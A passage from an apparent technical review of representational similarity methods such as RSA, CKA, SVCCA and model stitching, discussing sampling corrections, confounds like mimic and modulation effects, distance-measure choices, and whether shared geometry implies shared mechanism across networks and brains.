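Neuron sampling error doesn't arise when a researcher has access to every neuron in an artificial layer and wants to know only about that layer. In that case, it is enough to report debiased CKA with Song and colleagues' correction, the number of inputs and the width of each layer. If the neurons are only a sample, the correction has to account for the sampling of both inputs and neurons. Debiasing often makes estimates more variable, so a debiased score from few inputs needs an error bar even more than an ordinary score does.

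Murphy and colleagues recommend also reporting scores for shuffled and random data. Shuffling breaks the link between the two systems but keeps each one's geometry, so it gives a more realistic baseline than random numbers. A researcher who searched for the best pair of layers has to repeat the search for each shuffle, as Gröger and colleagues did in their recalibration of the platonic hypothesis.

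Xiong and colleagues recommend computing the error bar with a bootstrap that resamples inputs and neurons at the same time, similar to the two-factor bootstrap neuroscientists use to resample pictures and people. Both systems must get the same resampled inputs. Some inputs will appear more than once, and comparing two copies of the same input is another self-comparison, so it should be left out.

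The bootstrap is unreliable when the true CKD is zero or close to it, because the main source of variation disappears and the resampled values no longer vary as the estimate does. To test whether two systems have the same geometry, Xiong and colleagues suggest a permutation test or a "wild" bootstrap, which gives the data random weights instead of drawing new samples. The permutation test should randomly reassign neurons between the two systems, which would make no difference on average if both had the same geometry. Shuffling inputs would be wrong here because it tests whether the systems are unrelated.

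## Whether similar geometry means similar mechanism

RSA compares only how two systems arrange a set of inputs. It doesn't directly test their mechanisms, meaning which features of the inputs each system uses and how it turns them into an answer. Researchers still often take a high similarity score as evidence that two systems work in the same way. In 2015 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, one of the founders of RSA, wrote that object-recognition networks learn representations "highly similar to representations in human and nonhuman primate IT cortex". *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) quotes this as an example of how people in the field understand the method.

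### Different features, same geometry

Two systems can have similar RDMs even though they respond to different properties of their inputs, which Dujmović and colleagues call a mimic effect. Suppose one system represents only the shapes of objects and another represents only how shiny they are. Balloons and light bulbs are alike in both respects, and dogs differ from them in both, so the two systems will have similar RDMs if the test pictures show these three things. Dujmović and colleagues also describe a modulation effect, in which the score for the same two systems changes with the choice of test inputs.

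They first demonstrated both effects with points on a plane and two systems whose formulas they knew. One system's similarities depended on the straight-line distance between points (an RBF kernel), and the other's depended on the angle between them as seen from (0, 0) (a cosine kernel). The first dataset had clusters centred at (1, 8) and (8, 1), and the second had clusters at (1, 1) and (8, 8). The centres are 9.9 units apart in both datasets, but seen from (0, 0), they are 76 degrees apart in the first and lie in the same direction in the second. The two systems' geometries were highly correlated on the first dataset and only weakly correlated on the second.

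The next experiment used VGG-16 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. One learned from the original photographs. The others learned from photographs with one added pixel whose position indicated the class, so every ship, for example, had its pixel in the same place. These networks classified perfectly when the pixel was present and at about chance level when it was absent. The network trained on the original photographs ignored the pixel.

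Dujmović and colleagues chose the ten pixel positions with an iterative search. In one condition, the distances between positions had a rank correlation above 0.90 with the distances between classes in the ordinary network. In two others, the correlation was near zero or negative. On test images with the pixel, networks from the first condition had RSA scores with the ordinary network about as high as those between two ordinarily trained networks. The scores were much lower in the other two conditions, and low in all three when the pixel was missing.

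The same approach worked with brain recordings. Dujmović and colleagues used 3,200 images in eight categories and recordings of two macaques' responses to them in inferior temporal (IT) cortex. They added a patch of 5 by 5 white pixels, which the monkeys had never seen, to the images and trained new networks to rely on it. When the patch's positions followed the distances between categories in the macaque recordings, the networks matched the macaque cortex as well as a network trained on ImageNet and the unaltered images did.

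In both experiments the researchers fitted the positions to the system they wanted to mimic, so the results show only that mimicry is possible. In a final experiment, they tested whether mimicry could arise without such fitting. They used the human data from the 2008 study of people and monkeys, and placed the pixels by hand according to the hierarchy of categories. Pixels for animate things were closer to each other than to those for inanimate things, and pixels for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies.

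| System to match | Pixel positions that raised the score | RSA score with those positions | RSA score with other positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Fitted to its class distances | Near the ceiling | Much lower |
| Macaque IT cortex | Fitted to its category distances | Equal to that of a network trained on natural images | Significantly lower |
| Human IT cortex | Based on the category hierarchy | Equal to that of a network trained on natural images | Significantly lower |

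Many natural features probably follow such a hierarchy. Dogs and cats are more like each other than like aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture, so a system that used any one of these features could produce roughly the right clusters. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaken inferences about mechanism are likely, but acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether such a confound produced any published result.

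A pixel that marks only the category does not lead a network to arrange the pictures within a category as the brain does. Recomputing the correlation within each category, as Kriegeskorte and colleagues did for people and monkeys, should therefore reveal when a network matches the brain only because of such a pixel. It would not reveal a match caused by a confound such as texture, which also varies within categories.

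### Conflicting findings about brains and networks

The mimic effect could explain a long-standing conflict. Some studies find that convolutional networks and the visual cortex have correlated geometries, and conclude that the networks reveal how the cortex processes images. Others find that people and networks behave very differently. Both sets of results could be correct if networks and people recognize objects by different features, and those features vary together in the test photographs.

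The modulation effect could explain why RSA studies disagree. Dujmović and colleagues cite 2021 work by Yaoda Xu and Maryam Vaziri-Pashkam, who found that the match between networks and the human brain depends on the dataset.

Standard corrections for confounds may not help. Cui and colleagues subtract similarity that comes from the raw inputs, but researchers can subtract only structure they have measured. In natural photographs, the confound may be unknown and present in every image. Dujmović and colleagues instead recommend testing more varied datasets and running controlled experiments that change one feature at a time. They also suggest "controversial stimuli", images designed to make competing models give different answers.

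### What the choice of distance implies

Grujičić makes a related argument from the philosophy of science in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*. In a mechanistic explanation, the parts of the model must correspond to the parts of the brain that produce the behaviour. Grujičić argues that RSA cannot establish this correspondence because researchers use several distance measures, and each implies a different mechanism in the brain.

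Correlation distance ignores the average activity of a brain region, while Euclidean distance includes it. Using correlation distance therefore implies that later brain areas can distinguish animals from objects without information about how strongly the region responds overall, whereas Euclidean distance implies that the strength of the response helps distinguish them. Researchers usually choose one without testing which is relevant to recognizing objects.

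The choice of distance measure changed the conclusion of a 2014 study by Fernando Ramírez and colleagues. They scanned the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces, while people looked at faces turned to five angles from −90 to 90 degrees. They compared the hypothesis that each neuron prefers a single view with the hypothesis that neurons respond alike to mirror-image views, such as 45 degrees left and right. Correlation distance favoured the single-view hypothesis, but Euclidean distance did not distinguish between the two.

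Grujičić adds that even if researchers agreed on which distance to use, that would not determine what the activity represents. Robert Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that some convolutional networks rely heavily on texture, whereas people rely on shape. In 2021 Katherine Storrs and colleagues found that the geometries of such networks matched that of human IT cortex about equally well.

The argument is strongest against studies that draw a conclusion about mechanism from a single distance. A researcher could weaken it by showing that a result holds for several distances, or by testing which distance predicts behaviour. Grujičić proposes the second kind of test, checking whether networks with similar geometries also make similar errors on unusual images. Ding and colleagues, whom Grujičić cites as an exception to the general neglect of the question, use a similar procedure.

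### The defence of RSA

Defenders of RSA can reply that it tests only whether two systems have similar representational geometry. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) agrees, noting that neither RSA nor CKA was designed to establish that two systems have the same circuits. Dujmović and colleagues also say that their results are not an indictment of RSA. They recommend it for comparing brain data with an RDM built from a specific hypothesis, such as that differences in brightness explain the responses, because the researcher then knows what a match would mean. A match with another complex system is harder to interpret because nobody knows what produced that system's RDM.

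Some philosophers and psychologists hold that two systems with the same geometry represent the world alike by definition, a view Laakso and Cottrell defended against Fodor and Lepore. The mimic effect is no objection to this view, but the modulation effect is, because two systems might have the same geometry for one set of pictures and different geometries for another. The view also leaves open whether the visual system identifies objects by shape or by surface, which many neuroscientists want to know.

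The defence works for RSA as a statistic, but it doesn't justify the conclusions some researchers have drawn from RSA. In 2016, Radoslaw Cichy and colleagues compared a network with human brain activity and concluded that the task of categorizing objects produces the hierarchy of visual processing in the brain. That is a causal claim, so it needs evidence besides a correlation between RDMs.

### Matching scores, different neurons

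Two networks can also organize their neurons differently while responding to the same features. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* trained small convolutional networks to recognize handwritten digits, half of them with an added penalty that pushed neurons with the same preferred digit towards similar responses. The penalty produced groups of neurons that each specialized in one digit, whereas neurons in the ordinary networks responded in a graded way to several digits.

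To measure the difference, they treated each neuron as a point positioned by its responses to the inputs, and called the resulting cloud of points an encoding manifold. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance compares two clouds by finding the matching of points that best preserves the distances between neurons. RSA similarly compares distances between inputs, but which input in one system corresponds to which in the other is already known.

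The table gives the average similarity to ordinary networks, with 20 random seeds for each kind.

| Measure | Other ordinary networks | Clustered networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes, share of variance reproduced | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Organization of neurons | 0.958 | 0.502 |

For RSA, CKA and Procrustes, the differences between the columns were not statistically significant. This is largely expected because these measures ignore rotation, and a rotation can turn specialized neurons into graded ones without changing any distance between inputs. With the strongest penalty, CKA did fall to 0.94 and RSA to 0.90, while similarity in how the neurons were organized fell to 0.28.

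The clustered networks also used more separate pathways for each digit. The effect on behaviour was small. Average accuracy on heavily blurred digits was 28.2% for the clustered networks and 31.8% for the ordinary ones, and the difference was not significant at any single level of blur. The penalty also made individual neurons more selective, so the experiment can't separate the effects of grouping and selectivity.

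The same paper found that, in recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, a well-chosen 5% of the neurons was enough to produce RSA and CKA scores close to the maximum. Samples concentrated in a few regions of the encoding manifold scored nearly as well as samples spread across it, even though a concentrated sample of the retina leaves out most of its known cell types. A classifier based on nearest neighbours sometimes detected the loss. In one set of recordings from the mouse visual cortex, its score was 0.80 for a spread-out sample and 0.20 for a concentrated one.

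### Different scores, shared dynamics

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a low score that two networks must work differently. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues studied recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and feed their own activity back as input (*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, 2019). For each of three tasks, they trained 2,880 networks, using 30 seeds for each of the 96 combinations of four architectures, two nonlinear functions, three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights.

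In one task, networks received three signals that occasionally pulsed +1 or −1, and had to keep reporting the latest pulse from each. SVCCA scores separated the trained networks by architecture and by activation function, and CKA gave similar clusters.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues then looked for fixed points, which are states that a network stays in, or leaves only very slowly, while its input is constant. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three binary values, and unstable fixed points from which activity moved towards a stable one. For each network they drew a graph of these points, with links showing how likely activity was to move from one point to another. Networks with different architectures looked much more alike when compared by these graphs than when compared by SVCCA.

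The other tasks gave broadly similar results. Networks that produced a sine wave of a requested frequency had one fixed point for each frequency, with activity circling around it. Networks that added up one noisy signal while ignoring another had fixed points arranged roughly along a line. In this task, though, the arrangement differed somewhat between the two nonlinear functions, and some architectures spread the computation over more dimensions than others.

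Part of the agreement is expected, because a network that has to remember eight combinations needs about eight stable states. Graphs also leave out most of the geometry, so they have fewer ways to differ. Maheswaranathan and colleagues could compare only networks with the same number of fixed points, so for the memory task they discarded the rest, less than 10% of the total. Still, the graphs describe how these networks solve the task, and the SVCCA scores alone don't show this similarity.

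On the task with two noisy signals, SVCCA also scored a trained tanh network as more similar to untrained networks than to a trained ReLU network. The score therefore reflected the networks' design more than whether they could do the task.

### Equally learned features with unequal variance

Scores can also mislead when one feature takes up more of a layer's variance than another. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer network to output two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether the number of ones among four other inputs was odd. The network output both perfectly on new data, yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. The top two principal components showed almost no trace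 of the hard feature.

The order of learning explains part of the gap. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. Another reason for the gap is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, each of which produces a different pattern of activity. For example, it can build exclusive-or from different combinations of simpler operations. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted all activity related to its inputs, the gap disappeared. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that other researchers have found similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

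The formula for linear CKA shows how much this can matter. Suppose two networks compute the same two unrelated features, but the easy one has 90% of the variance in the first network and 10% in the second, perhaps because the networks learned the features in a different order. Linear CKA is then (0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.9)/(0.9² + 0.1²), or 0.22. These networks compute the same features, yet they score much lower than the two layers in an earlier example, which shared only a component with 90% of the variance and scored 0.999.

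### When a hard task forces agreement

These examples show that similar geometry and similar mechanism can occur separately, but not how often they do. *Contravariance Theory*, by Dan Yamins and Aran Nayebi, gives conditions under which they should occur together. Its basic idea is that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are for a network of a given size to solve it.

Yamins and Nayebi first consider two networks whose activity is related by a linear map (with a possible shift) both before and after a nonlinear function. With ReLU, each neuron's output bends where its input crosses zero. For the linear relation to hold both before and after ReLU, the map must carry every bend in one network onto a bend in the other. Each neuron whose bend affects the next layer must therefore match a single neuron in the other network, apart from a change of scale. If a layer has *d* neurons and the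 task requires at least *m* whose bends affect the next layer, at least *m*/*d* of the neurons must match. For example, if a 512-neuron layer needs 400 such neurons, at least 78% must match.

They then prove that if two minimal networks (roughly, ones with no redundant neurons) match at the last layer, they almost always match neuron by neuron in the earlier layers too. The exceptions make up a vanishingly small share of all possible weights. For transformers, the neuron-level result applies inside the attention and feed-forward parts but not to the residual stream, whose axes have no special role.

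Many trained networks are probably far from meeting the minimality condition, since Raghu and colleagues found that 25 directions in a 512-neuron layer preserved almost all of the network's accuracy. The digit networks with different groupings of neurons are consistent with this, because recognizing handwritten digits is an easy task with many possible solutions. The networks that relied on a single pixel aren't counterexamples either, because they had solved a much easier task than the ordinary network and failed once the pixel was removed.

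Even when the theorem applies, RSA and CKA may not reveal the agreement. Both scores depend on how many copies of each neuron a network has, as the earlier duplication example showed for CKA. Yamins and Nayebi show that the table of similarities splits into a core that reflects the task and a remainder that reflects this redundancy. The remainder can dominate the raw score but can be removed. Recording from an uneven sample of a brain region has the same effect as adding copies, because the sample over-represents some kinds of neuron.

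The theory predicts that, among networks that perform well, similarity measured by linear regression should follow behaviour more closely than RSA or CKA does. Bo and colleagues found the opposite in 2024. Yamins and Nayebi suggest this is because many networks in that study had random weights or performed poorly. Nobody has yet tested this by repeating the comparison with only networks that perform well.

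### Same activity, different learning

Two models can also have exactly the same activity and still learn differently from new examples. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves this for a network's output layer. After one example, the direction in which training changes that layer's weights depends on two lists of numbers, the activations *a* that enter the layer and the errors *e* in its outputs. For two examples, the dot product of the weight changes is

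(*a* · *a*′)(*e* · *e*′).

Suppose two tasks use the same photographs and the same hidden layers, but one has the labels "cat" and "dog" and the other "indoors" and "outdoors". If each task's error is computed only on its own labels, the errors fall in different entries of the output, so *e* · *e*′ is zero. Training on the two tasks then changes entirely separate weights, even though any measure computed from the activations shows a perfect match.

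The paper also tested the language model Llama-3.1-8B with prompts that ended in "The answer is" and varied only the expected answers, such as "Yes" and "No" or "True" and "False". The activations before the answer were identical, but training on one pair of words helped with some of the other pairs much more than the rest. When used to predict which pair would help most, similarity of activations was right 20% of the time, no better than guessing, while a measure that combined activations and errors was right 66.7% of the time.

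On 100 more varied sources of text, activations alone did about as well (46.3%) as the combined measure (45.7%). Activations are therefore often useful for predicting what will transfer, but they can't fully predict it because they contain no information about the correct answers. The proof covers only output layers that share a set of possible outputs.

### Stitching networks together

Instead of comparing recorded activity, a researcher can test whether one network is able to use another's representation. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced a method for this in 2015, now known as model stitching:

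1. Take the early layers of one trained network and the later layers of another, and keep all their weights fixed.
2. Put a simple connecting layer between them. For convolutional networks, it usually applies the same linear mixture of channels at every position in the grid.
3. Train only the connecting layer, usually on the original task.
4. Measure how much less accurate the combined network is than the original ones.

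Lenc and Vedaldi found that the early layers of image classifiers were largely interchangeable, even between networks trained on different collections of photographs, while later layers were less so.

Stitching and CKA can give different results even in simple cases. In the worked example, linear CKA between *X* and *Z* is only 0.47, but a connecting layer could turn *X* into *Z* exactly, so a network that normally receives *Z* could run on *X* without any loss.

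A similar disagreement appears in trained networks. In 2021 Yamini Bansal, Preetum Nakkiran and Boaz Barak stitched together image networks trained with labels and networks trained without them, and found little loss of accuracy. The same year, Tom Grigg and colleagues used CKA to compare the two kinds of training and found that the representations diverged quickly in the last few layers. The experiments used different networks and data, so they don't contradict each other directly. But a difference in geometry that a linear layer can undo would lower CKA without reducing the stitched network's accuracy.

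Stitching results can also depend on which network supplies the early layers. Bansal and colleagues found that replacing a weaker network's early layers with ones trained on more data could improve the network. CKA gives the same score whichever representation comes first, so it can't show which of the two is more useful.

The main weakness of stitching is that the connecting layer is itself trained and may perform part of the computation. Adriano Hernandez and colleagues reported in 2023 that small ResNets could be stitched with high accuracy even when the representation passed in came from a much later layer than the one it replaced. The connecting layer seems to have converted this later representation back into one the remaining layers could use. Damian Smith, Harvey Mannering and Antonia Marcu (2025) stitched together networks that relied on quite different features, and even successfully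 stitched clustered random noise into trained image classifiers. Restricting the connecting layer, for example to rotations, limits how much it can compute, but researchers must then decide again which transformations to ignore.

Stitching can therefore be confounded in the same way as RSA. On photographs that contain the telltale pixel, a connecting layer could learn to map each pixel position to the activity that an ordinary network produces for the corresponding class, and the stitched network would classify well. Removing the pixel from the test photographs would reveal the difference in mechanism.
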